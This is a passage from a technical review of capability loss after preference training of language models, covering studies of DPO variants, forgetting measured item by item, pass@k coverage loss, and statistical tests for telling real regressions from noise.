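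In a third study, scores on general tests barely changed after training. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) describes about 240 training runs on Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, so they concerned school arithmetic rather than people's preferences among answers. DPO raised the GSM8K score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 31.16 to 49.08. To check whether other abilities declined, Li averaged scores on three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). The starting model averaged 59.30, and its average stayed within 0.29 points of that under all six training methods. At 7 billion parameters, the largest change was a fall of 0.56.

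Li concludes that no method degraded general capabilities, but three multiple-choice tests cannot support a conclusion that broad. The experiment did not cover code or instruction following, and both models in Kim and colleagues' helpfulness runs lost the most on IFEval, an instruction-following test. Li also lists human preference data among the things still to test. The result is good evidence that a short round of DPO on arithmetic need not damage performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions.

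| Study and model | Training comparisons | Learning rate | Change in GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Human, about helpfulness | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −8.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Human, about helpfulness | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.2 |
| Lan and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Model's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | +2.1 |
| Lan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Model's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | −10.4 |
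| Li, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Model's own attempts at GSM8K problems | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | +17.9 |
| Li, Qwen2.5-7B | Model's own attempts at GSM8K problems | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | +8.0 |

All six runs used DPO with β = 0.1 and started from models that their developers had already post-trained, so differences in β or the use of a raw base model can't explain the disagreement. The learning rate doesn't explain it in any simple way either, since the largest loss came with the smallest rate.

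### Which differences the experiments isolated

Comparisons between the studies change several things at once, so the best evidence about causes comes from comparisons within a study.

Capability loss depends on the starting model, even when the training is the same. Kim and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on the same pairs with the same learning rate, β and number of passes, and average capability fell by 5.35 points in Llama and 2.31 in Qwen. The models differ in pretraining data, design and earlier post-training, so the experiment does not show why Qwen lost less. Qwen is not protected in general, since its arithmetic got worse in Lan and colleagues' run.

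The effect of preference training also depends on what people were asked to prefer. When Kim and colleagues replaced the helpfulness comparisons with a similar number about harmlessness, Qwen's HumanEval score stayed at 84.15, but its GSM8K score fell from 84.08 to 80.74. Helpfulness training had lowered its HumanEval score by 4.9 points and left its arithmetic unaffected. HumanEval is too small for that fall to be strong evidence, but the example shows how an average score can hide the skill that a particular set of comparisons damages.

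Individual pairs within one dataset carry very different risks. Kim and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF pairs by a quantity they call the reference margin,

$$\Delta p_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x),$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. A large positive margin means that the reference model already finds the chosen answer much more natural than the rejected one, so the pair has little to teach. With a large negative margin, the model must overturn a strong existing tendency, which takes big changes to its parameters. The researchers counted both as risky, and positive margins as riskier, because that matched their observations.

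They then split the pairs into five equal groups and trained a separate copy of Llama on each. Average capability fell by 0.08 points with the lowest-risk group and by 3.48 points with the highest-risk group. Preference accuracy also rose less with the highest-risk group, by 1.75 points compared with 3.33. Because the groups were the same size and every copy started from the same model, this is fairly direct evidence that the choice of pairs affects the alignment tax.

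Sorting by the difference in length between the two answers gave a weaker pattern, with capability loss rising unevenly from 0.38 points in the safest group to 2.19 in the riskiest. The third measure was the overlap in vocabulary between a preference pair and the material of general capability tests. Groups with more overlap did not forget more (0.95 points in the lowest-overlap group, 0.85 in the highest), but they gained less preference accuracy (3.80 points in the lowest, 1.67 in the highest). Overlap therefore helps to predict which pairs will teach the preference, but these results cast doubt on Kim and colleagues' argument that shared vocabulary causes forgetting by making the two kinds of training conflict.

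The strength of the KL penalty, β, has roughly the effect that theory predicts. Kim and colleagues tried five values from 0.01 to 0.5, and smaller values generally shifted the balance from capability towards preference accuracy. But how far training moves the model also depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. Kim's full helpfulness run made roughly 1,000 updates on batches of 128 pairs, while the stated settings of Li's DPO runs work out at about 150 updates on eight examples each. A model trained so little may well stay close to its old scores on general tests whatever the preferences are about, and Li did not test longer runs on human comparisons.

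The effect of model size is harder to judge. Li varied size within one model family, but only with arithmetic pairs, and the 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. LoRA and full training differed little at 3 billion parameters, so LoRA probably isn't responsible for the small changes on general tests at 7 billion. These runs don't show whether larger models lose less capability when the comparisons come from people.

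Including mathematics in the training mix may affect the results, but none of these experiments isolated its effect. Li's models were trained on problems from the same collection as the GSM8K test, so a higher score was the intended result. Lan and colleagues illustrate their method with a school arithmetic problem, which suggests that their training requests included some mathematics, but Qwen's arithmetic still got worse. Isolating the effect would require training one model twice on the same comparisons, once with the mathematics removed, for the same number of updates.

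The form of the loss made little difference in one study and a large difference in another. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. After correction for multiple comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO on GSM8K, and one, SimPO, was worse by 11.5 points. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO had the highest GSM8K score of the methods tested, so the ranking depends on model size. Lan and colleagues changed the loss and recovered most of the arithmetic ability Qwen had lost. The two findings can both be right, because Lan and colleagues' loss also uses information about how much better the chosen answer is, and their comparisons were not about one narrow skill.

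Chance also accounts for some of the variation. Two of Li's DPO runs at 3 billion parameters differed only in their random seed, which sets the order of the training data, and they scored 16.45% and 12.43% on GSM8K. Li noticed this spread only after fixing a bug that had given every seed the same order, making earlier repeats identical. The capability tables of Kim and colleagues and Lan and colleagues give one score per method and benchmark. Llama's gain of 2.1 points on GSM8K, about 28 problems, could plausibly disappear in a second run, but falls of 8.6 and 10.4 points are much harder to attribute to chance.

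### What the remedies achieved

Lin and colleagues compared several ways to limit the tax: stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, training with LoRA, training the new model to imitate the old one's output, and averaging the two models. All of these preserved some capability and all gave up some reward. For a given level of reward, averaging kept more capability than nearly all the others. It needs no further training, only a weighted mean of the parameters θ of the two models:

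$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{aligned}}.$$

At α = 0 this is the reference model, and at α = 1 it is the aligned model. A developer can try many values in between and choose the one with the best pair of scores.

They also tested the InstructGPT method of mixing in pretraining text. Even with four times as much of this text as preference data, the method beat averaging only on reading comprehension and did worse on common sense and translation. The added text came to 400 million tokens, about 0.03% of the model's pretraining data, and some skills may hardly have appeared in it. A stronger KL penalty also reduced forgetting, but it lowered reward more than averaging did. With a penalty below 0.05, the reinforcement learning run collapsed before reaching its best reward.

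Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging by assuming that a model relies on many imperfect cues. If two models solve similar tasks with different cues, their average can use both sets, which are less likely to fail together. Averaging doesn't bring this benefit if the tasks have nothing in common. The gain should therefore be greatest in a network's early layers, which tend to represent basic features of words that chat and translation share. When the researchers averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the language scores rose. This result fits their proof, although the proof concerns a much simpler classifier.

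Lin and colleagues then used a different α for each third of the layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, which others had already trained with DPO, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 8.10% to 9.32%, reading comprehension from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. These gains are small. On AlpacaEval, 1.2 points is about ten of the 805 instructions. The figures compare the averaged model only with the aligned one, so they don't measure how much of the original tax the averaging recovered. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the tax.

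Lan and colleagues propose MaPPO for pairs in which both answers are good. In their example, a printer prints 17 pages a minute and the user asks how long 200 pages will take. Both answers correctly give 12 minutes, and the reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91. DPO still pushes their probabilities apart. MaPPO multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by the gap between the two rewards, here 0.04, so training barely lowers the rejected answer's probability. When the gap is 1, the loss is the same as DPO's.

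On this example, DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen answer from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. Among held-out pairs whose rewards differed by no more than 0.1, DPO made both answers less likely in 75.9% of cases, compared with 22.6% for MaPPO. This is the displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. Qwen scored 80.1 on GSM8K after MaPPO, close to its original 81.7, and 71.3 after DPO. MaPPO also led to higher scores than DPO on AlpacaEval (a 38.24% win rate) and Arena-Hard (59.2).

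A likely explanation is that Qwen, which already solved most such problems, often produced eight sound solutions, and DPO then trained it to avoid one of them. Lan and colleagues did not test this by removing the mathematics problems, so it remains a conjecture. They also had five human raters compare the two Qwen models' answers to each of 1,000 requests, and the majority preferred MaPPO's answer in 59.4% of cases. This result supports MaPPO over DPO, but because both models were already aligned, it doesn't show how either compares with the model before training.

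Kim and colleagues changed the data instead of the loss. Their method, BALIGN, scores each pair on the three quantities described above, puts the scores on a common scale, adds them, and trains on the 5% of pairs with the lowest total, which is about 2,200 pairs for the helpfulness data. They compared it with other ways of choosing the same number of pairs, including a random draw and Selective DPO, which keeps the pairs that are easiest for other models trained by DPO.

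| Training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fall in average capability (points) | Rise in preference accuracy (points) | GSM8K (84.91 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 43,835 | 5.35 | 3.76 | 76.27 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 | 3.16 | 83.17 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | 5.18 | 5.64 | 79.30 |
| BALIGN, 5% | 0.86 | 4.61 | 85.60 |

BALIGN nearly eliminated the capability loss and taught the preference better than the full dataset did. But the random draw had already removed about three fifths of the loss, so much of the benefit came from training less. Three passes over 5% of the pairs take about 50 updates, compared with roughly 1,000 for three passes over the full dataset. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of fewer pairs from that of fewer updates, and stopping a full run early might have preserved some of the same capability. Selective DPO raised preference accuracy more than any other method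 in the table, but training on its small subset reduced capability almost as much as training on the full dataset.

With the harmlessness comparisons, careful selection helped Llama's capability even less. Capability fell by 1.08 points after training on a random 5% of the pairs and by 0.93 after training on BALIGN's 5%. BALIGN's advantage was in preference accuracy, which rose by 10.82 points, compared with 7.00 for the random pairs. BALIGN's vocabulary score also uses a sample from the same benchmarks on which Kim and colleagues tested the models, so the method may protect other skills less well. Developers deciding whether to use such a filter should compare it with training on a random sample of the same size for the same number of updates.

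## Comparisons of released models that show what averages hide

The training experiments above used small models and data that the researchers chose themselves. Researchers can study the effects of a developer's full post-training by downloading the published checkpoints from before and after it, giving both the same test items, and comparing the answers item by item. They pay only to run the models, so one study can cover dozens of pairs.

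Comparisons of released models don't control for the training recipe. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through SFT, preference training and often reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they rarely disclose the proportions in full. A lower score could come from any of these stages, so it can't be attributed to preference training alone.

### Answers lost and answers gained

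An average can hold steady while a model exchanges one set of correct answers for another. A user who asks about one American president gains nothing if the model has forgotten him and learned about a different one. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the changes in each direction:

$$F = \frac{\text{items right before, wrong after}}{N}, \qquad BT = \frac{\text{items wrong before, right after}}{N}.$$

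F is forgetting, BT is backward transfer, and N is the number of items. The change in accuracy is BT − F, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison doesn't show how large F and BT each are.

A model might answer 80% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before training and 79% after it, having lost 60 correct answers and gained 50. The average would fall by one percentage point, but F would be 6% and BT 5%, so the model's result would have changed on 110 questions.

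Some of those changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Each correct guess then comes with k − 1 wrong ones on average, so the share of lucky answers is the error rate divided by k − 1. They multiply this share before training by the error rate after it to estimate how many losses chance would produce:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),$$

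where a is accuracy. In the example this is (0.20/3) × 0.21 = 1.4%. The correction for gains has the same value, which leaves F at about 4.6% and BT at about 3.6%.

This correction can be much too small because it gives a lucky guess the same chance of becoming an error as any other item, 21% in the example. If the model has to guess again after training, it will be wrong 75% of the time. Suppose the model could answer 733 items without guessing before training, forgot 13 of them, and both before and after training made a fresh guess at every item it couldn't answer. Guessing alone would then produce about 50 losses and 50 gains, and the 13 forgotten items would add about 10 losses. The result is again 60 lost and 50 gained, although real forgetting is only 1.3%.

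That case is extreme, because real models often repeat the same wrong answer. INTELLECT-2, a released 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, gives a rough idea of the noise. It lost 1.3% and gained 1.4% after correction, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training had hardly changed it. Weaker models guess more and may well show more noise. Evaluators can measure the noise by running the old checkpoint twice and counting how many items change between runs.

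### Losses by training stage and subject

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 public benchmarks, which they divided into about 100 smaller tests and grouped by subject. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning before choosing an option. The results below are for instruction tuning, meaning everything done to a base model to produce the developer's "Instruct" release. The figures are percentages of items, after the chance correction.

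| Subject group | Qwen2.5-7B: lost | Gained | Llama-3.1-8B: lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.2 | 19.0 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| Logic | 8.4 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| Common sense | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Science and technology | 5.4 | 11.9 | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| Liberal arts | 6.6 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Language | 9.2 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Knowledge | 15.0 | 7.5 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Culture | 16.5 | 5.2 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
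| All | 8.2 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

Llama's overall accuracy rose by only about half a point, but its answers to 22% of items changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Its large losses in culture and knowledge almost cancelled its gains in mathematics, logic and science.

The group names are broader than the tests they cover. "Culture" consists of two tasks, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and recommending films. "Knowledge" includes factual questions, but also counting objects and answering questions about children's stories. The losses are large enough to take seriously, but they don't show that instruction tuning erodes cultural knowledge in general.

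The gains in mathematics call for even more caution. Harmon and colleagues gave the base models worked examples and, on MMLU, had these models answer without written reasoning. The Instruct models reasoned first. Seven of the nine tests in the mathematics group come from MMLU, so some of the 19-point gain probably comes from letting the Instruct models work the problem out before answering. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain from instruction tuning to better access to existing knowledge.

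Results also differ by training stage. These models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each row compares a model with the checkpoint it was trained from.

| Training | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Llama | 9.3 | 15.4 |
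| Reasoning training of an Instruct model, little data | s1.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an Instruct model, much varied data | OpenThinker3 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning training of an Instruct model, much data about code | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Training a base model to reason brought the largest gains and usually lost only slightly more items than instruction tuning did. R1-Distill-Llama, for example, gained 35.0% of the mathematics items and lost 3.3%. Further training on code or mathematics alone gave less favourable results. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, gained 1.6% of the liberal arts items and lost 20.0%.

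Many of the worst results came from format failures, which the theory section distinguishes from lost knowledge. The Nemotron model often put its answers inside Python code, or replied with a number when the question asked for a letter. Harmon and colleagues could produce or mostly remove apparent forgetting in Qwen2.5-Coder by changing the prompt. When asked a chat-style question, the model gave an answer followed by code, and the scoring program could not always extract its choice. Adding worked examples to the prompt fixed much of this.

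Larger models generally lost less. Qwen2.5 lost 8.5% of items to instruction tuning at 3 billion parameters and 6.7% at 32 billion. In the knowledge group, however, the loss rose from 6.8% to 15.3%, with a peak of 23.4% at 14 billion.

The conference abstract of *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (ICLR 2026) calls forgetting after instruction tuning minimal, while the full paper calls it low to moderate. Most of these Instruct models would satisfy a developer who accepts a one-point fall in the average, but a customer who relies on particular answers could still find that one in twelve has become wrong.

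### Skills outside the usual tests

Item-level counts can only find losses on the items a benchmark contains. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider range of tests, with about 14,500 items from 30 benchmarks divided into three groups. "Can" covers what a model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning and work in other languages. "Will" covers its default behaviour, such as when it refuses and how much it writes. "How" covers the way it carries out instructions, including output formats, tool use and keeping track of earlier turns in a conversation.

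Thede and colleagues further trained released models themselves, so the procedure for that training is known. They started from seven instruction-tuned models of the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. For each of two fields, law and medicine, they used 60,000 examples for SFT and 126,000 comparisons for DPO, mixing specialist and general material. They report relative changes, so a drop in score from 50 to 45 counts as 10%.

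The most striking case is Qwen 3 Next 80B after training on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval, the test of verifiable instructions, but its multilingual robustness score fell by 16.4%. That score comes from school mathematics problems translated into several languages and from a second multilingual suite. A developer who tested only in English could have released this model to users in Thailand or Kenya without noticing the loss.

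SFT did more damage than DPO in these experiments. On the legal data, SFT lowered multilingual robustness by up to 29.4% in the Llama family, compared with about 9% for DPO. It also cut Llama's instruction-following score by 13.5%. When Thede and colleagues ran DPO after SFT, that score ended only 1.7% below the original model's. A comparison with the SFT checkpoint, the usual reference model, would therefore show a gain in capability from preference training here, although the two stages together still caused a small loss relative to the original model.

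This result doesn't show that DPO is safe in general. In Kim and colleagues' run on helpfulness comparisons, DPO alone lowered Llama's IFEval score by almost 10 points. Kim and colleagues made three passes over their data, while Thede and colleagues made one, and the two groups used different comparisons. The SFT and DPO data in *CapTrack* also differed in size and content, so the contrast between the methods partly reflects the data. But Thede and colleagues found a similar contrast when they replaced the legal mixture with general training data.

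Not every drift in the suite is a loss. SFT on legal data shortened Gemma's answers by 39.3%, which some lawyers would welcome. It also made Gemma answer 54.9% fewer questions that lacked necessary information. Thede and colleagues count this as severe forgetting, but declining to answer may be the right response to an incomplete question. DPO made Llama refuse 7.1% fewer unsafe requests, a change that is harder to defend and that would not show up in MMLU or AlpacaEval scores. Evaluators have to decide in advance which changes count as harm for their users.

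Both studies also tested weight averaging, which had preserved capability well in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Thede and colleagues found that mixing in more of the original model preserved general skills but lost some of the gains in legal skill. When Harmon and colleagues averaged Qwen2.5-Instruct with OpenThinker3, the resulting model often repeated words without reaching an answer. They suggest that these two models had diverged more than those in earlier averaging studies. That seems plausible, since averaging depends on the two sets of weights being compatible.

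### One attempt or many

The comparisons so far gave each model one attempt at each item. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries will usually fail on a single attempt, but a system that makes many attempts and checks them could still use the correct solution. Pass@k, the usual score for coding tests, measures how often at least one of k attempts succeeds.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares pass@1 and pass@k before and after post-training in 14 published pairs of models from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, with roughly 3 to 35 billion parameters. Every model had 128 attempts at each task, on three benchmarks in which the model acts over several steps. BFCL tests the use of software functions, and ACEBench tests similar skills. In WebShop, the model searches an online shop for a product that meets every requirement in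 an instruction. The environment checks what the model has done, so a lucky final answer is less likely to pass than on a mathematics test.

Their measure starts from the benefit of retrying. For a budget of K attempts,

$$S(K) = \frac{\text{pass@}K - m}{1-\text{pass@}1}, \qquad \text{Tax}(K) = S_{\text{base}}(K) - S_{\text{post}}(K).$$

Here m is the average of pass@1, pass@2 and so on up to pass@(K − 1). S is zero if further attempts never help, and grows when tasks that failed at first succeed later. Dividing by 1 − pass@1 adjusts for how many tasks failed on the first attempt. Oh and colleagues call the difference the calibrated sharpening tax, because post-training sharpens the model's output, concentrating it on a few answers.

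Some invented models show how the measure behaves with ten attempts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | S(10) | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: solves every task 20% of the time | 20% | 89% | 0.35 | |
| Post-trained A: always solves half the tasks, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.35 |
| Post-trained B: solves every task 50% of the time | 50% | 99.9% | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Model A has lost coverage, and the base model overtakes it at the fourth attempt. Model B outperforms the base model at every number of attempts, but it also has a positive tax because it succeeds sooner and so gains less from retrying. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a positive tax can reflect either lost coverage or earlier success.

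In their main result, with 128 attempts, the calibrated tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. The tax can be positive even when the base model doesn't solve more tasks. In a smaller comparison of eight pairs with 32 attempts per task, the base model had higher coverage in 12 of 24 combinations, including six of the eight on ACEBench but only two of the eight on BFCL. Coverage loss was common in these models, but much less common than a positive tax.

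Where post-training did reduce the share of tasks a model solved in repeated attempts, the drop could be large. The post-trained version of Gemma-4-31B solved about 40% of WebShop tasks on a single attempt, compared with 18% for the base model. But with 128 attempts per task, the post-trained model solved only 56.0% of the tasks at least once, compared with 87.6% for the base model.

| Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, 128 attempts per task | Base | Post-trained |
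|---|---|---|
| Succeeded every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Succeeded sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The base model overtook the post-trained one after about three attempts. In the smallest Gemma-4 pair it had not caught up after 128.

The two versions were tested under different conditions. Oh and colleagues gave the base models a plain-text prompt explaining how to call tools, and a program that read their replies. Without this help, six of eight base models scored zero on BFCL. The post-trained models used each benchmark's standard set-up, with their optional "thinking" mode off. Turning it on for two of them improved their coverage, but the base models still caught up. Both versions sampled at the same temperature. A higher temperature raises coverage but lowers single-attempt accuracy, so a developer could probably recover some of the lost coverage without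 retraining.

A training experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about cause, because the starting checkpoint and the training recipe are both known. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Averaged over five runs, pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, while pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. The reward was success in the game, so this isn't preference training.

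They then sampled the model's practice attempts at a higher temperature on puzzles it kept failing and a lower one on those it had mastered. This raised pass@1 to 61.1% and left pass@128 at 69.7%, so much of the loss was avoidable, at least in a small puzzle game.

### When lost coverage matters

People who ask a chatbot a question and read one reply should care about pass@1, as should people whose agents take actions that are hard to undo. For a shopping assistant that places orders by itself, the 26% of WebShop tasks that Gemma-4's post-trained version solved every time matter more than the 87.6% that the base model solved at least once, because customers won't accept many wrong orders before the right one.

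Coverage is most useful when results are easy to check. A programmer with a good test suite can generate fifty patches and keep one that passes, and a mathematician can run many attempted proofs through a proof checker. For them, a model that usually fails but occasionally finds a rare solution may be the better tool. Without a checker, ten candidates are hardly better than one, because a candidate picked at random is no more likely to be correct than a single attempt. A person checking the base Gemma model's attempts by hand would have to reject more than four in five, since its success rate is 18%.

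Developers who plan more reinforcement learning should also care if preference training leaves a model never solving tasks it used to solve sometimes. Some common reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. The next stage of training would then have fewer tasks to learn from, even if every user is satisfied with the current model.

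A developer who uses pass@k as a regression test should compare it directly at the number of attempts that the product or the next training stage will use. The sharpening tax is more useful as an early warning. Oh and colleagues found that the tax at eight attempts predicted the ranking of taxes at 32 attempts with a rank correlation of 0.85. HumanEval suits this kind of test because every program is run against prepared test cases, but MMLU does not, because random guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of 94%.

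## Telling a real regression from noise and scoring errors

A model's score can fall after preference training even if the model is no worse. The drop may be due to chance on this set of items, or the scoring program may have misread the model's answers. A test can also miss a real loss because it has too few items or faulty ones. Statistics can show how large a change could occur by chance, but an evaluator usually has to read the answers to find scoring errors.

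### Why both models must answer the same items

Suppose a developer gives GSM8K's 1,319 problems to the reference model and the aligned model, with these invented results:

| | Aligned model right | Aligned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference model right** | 985 | 70 |
| **Reference model wrong** | 50 | 214 |

The reference model solved 1,055 problems (80.0%) and the aligned model 1,035 (78.5%), a drop of 1.5 points. Only the 120 problems whose result changed, 70 newly wrong and 50 newly right, are evidence about this difference.

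If training had left accuracy alone, each changed result would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar built a test on this idea. With b items lost and c gained, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{20^2}{120} = 3.33.$$

By convention, a change is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. That requires a statistic above 3.84, so this fall is not significant (p is about 0.07).

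The same counts give the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured change. With N items it is

$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = 0.83 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −3.1 to +0.1 points.

If the two models had answered different sets of 1,319 problems, one set might have been harder. The standard error would then be 1.58 points, and the interval would run from −4.6 to +1.6. The developer would need about 3.6 times as many problems per model to match the precision of the paired comparison.

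Evaluation software often prints a standard error beside each model's score. Combining the two errors as if the models had taken different tests can overstate the error of the difference between their scores, so that a real loss looks like noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, calculate that the result is about 2.2 times too large when both models get half the items right and differ on a tenth of them.

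### Why "no significant fall" does not mean "no fall"

The interval for the GSM8K result includes a fall of 3 points as well as no fall, so the result does not prove that preference training did no harm. McNemar's test shows only whether the data rule out "no change", not whether they rule out a harmful loss.

This way of reading the test also rewards poor evaluation, because a developer who uses only ten problems will rarely find a statistically significant drop in score, even if the model has become much worse.

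*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) found that language researchers often used tests too small to detect the effects they were looking for. For example, MRPC tests whether models can judge if two sentences mean the same thing, using 1,725 sentence pairs. A new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.62 points to have an 80% chance of a significant result, but papers that claimed progress reported an average gain of 0.63. Significant results from small tests also exaggerate small differences, because these differences reach significance only when chance makes them look larger.

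Those models are long out of date, but evaluators can still use the method. They choose a number of items, a true difference between two models and the share of items on which the models agree. Then they simulate thousands of results and count how often the test detects the difference.

### Showing that a fall is small enough

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer sets a margin δ, the largest acceptable fall, and starts from the assumption that the true fall is at least that large. The aligned model passes only if the data rule this out, which requires

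$$\text{change} - 1.645 \times SE > -\delta.$$

The left side is the one-sided 95% lower bound. In the GSM8K example it is about −2.9 points, so the model fails a 2-point margin. The developer has shown neither that the model got worse nor that any loss is smaller than 2 points, and needs more test items.

Two further invented results show how the size of the benchmark affects the outcome:

| Benchmark | Lost | Gained | Change (points) | 95% interval | One-sided lower bound | Significant fall? | Within a 2-point margin? |
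|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 164 tasks | 12 | 6 | −3.7 | −8.7 to +1.4 | −7.9 | No | Not shown |
| GSM8K, 1,319 problems | 70 | 50 | −1.5 | −3.1 to +0.1 | −2.9 | No | Not shown |
| MMLU, 14,042 questions | 720 | 620 | −0.7 | −1.2 to −0.2 | −1.1 | Yes | Yes |

MMLU is the only benchmark with a significant fall, and also the only one the model passes. It has 14,042 questions, enough for the developer to be fairly sure that the model got worse, but by less than 2 points.

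A developer can work out beforehand which margins a benchmark can support. If f is the share of items whose result changes and the model is truly no worse, an 80% chance of passing requires about

$$N \approx \frac{6.2\,f}{\delta^2}$$

items. Turned round, the formula gives the smallest usable margin for each benchmark, in points:

| Benchmark | 3% of items change | 9% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
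| HumanEval | 3.4 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| MMLU | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The HumanEval figures are rough because the results change on so few of its 164 tasks. Each task is worth 0.6 points, so a one-point margin would allow only one extra failure. HumanEval can reveal a collapse in coding ability, but a single run can't show that a model's ability has stayed within a point or two of what it was.

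### Equivalence and the choice of margin

Equivalence testing adds an upper limit. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks separately that the score has not fallen by δ or more and has not risen by δ or more. With each test at the 5% level, a model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −δ and +δ. Drug researchers use the method to check that a generic medicine delivers about the same amount of the drug as the original.

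A non-inferiority test is enough when a developer is checking for lost capability, because improvement is no reason to reject a model. An equivalence test is better when a change in either direction would be a concern, as with the rate at which a model refuses ordinary requests.

The 90% interval in the GSM8K example runs from −2.9 to −0.2 points, so the model fails at a margin of 2 points and passes at a margin of 3. A developer who chose the margin after seeing the result could get either verdict.

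How large a drop to accept depends on how much harm it would do, which no formula can determine. A one-point drop matters more near the top of the scale. If a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 94%, it makes a fifth more errors. Small losses can also add up over several releases. If each of five successive models scores one point lower than its predecessor, all five may pass a test that allows a 2-point drop, even though the total loss is 5 points. Developers should therefore also compare each release with a fixed older model.

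### Testing many benchmarks at once

With 20 independent benchmarks and a 5% false alarm rate on each, a model that has not got worse still has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" fall. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. When Li compared 19 variants of DPO with the original, the threshold became 0.0026. The variant ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO over five runs, but its p-value was 0.013, so it did not count as significantly better. The correction prevents many false claims, but here it may have ruled out a real improvement.

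If a model must pass a non-inferiority test on every benchmark, the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. When each test is run at the 5% level, a model with an unacceptable fall on one benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing all of them is no higher. But this rule will often reject good models. If a model from a harmless training run has an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 26% chance of passing all six.

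Kübler and colleagues looked for ways to combine benchmarks when they tested quantized models, which store numbers at lower precision to make them cheaper to run. They used a one-sided form of McNemar's test that looks only for falls. It gives the exact probability of at least b losses among b + c changes if losses and gains are equally likely. For 70 losses among 120 changes, this probability is about 0.041, so the GSM8K fall is significant in this test, although it was not in the two-sided test. The one-sided test suits a regression check, but it is valid only if the developer chooses it before seeing which way the score moved.

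They combine the results in three ways:

- The pooled test treats all the benchmarks as one large test. It works best when the damage is spread widely.
- The max drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest sign of a fall and uses simulation to find how often chance would produce one as strong somewhere in the set. It works best when training has damaged a single skill.
- Fisher's method combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks and is a compromise between the other two.

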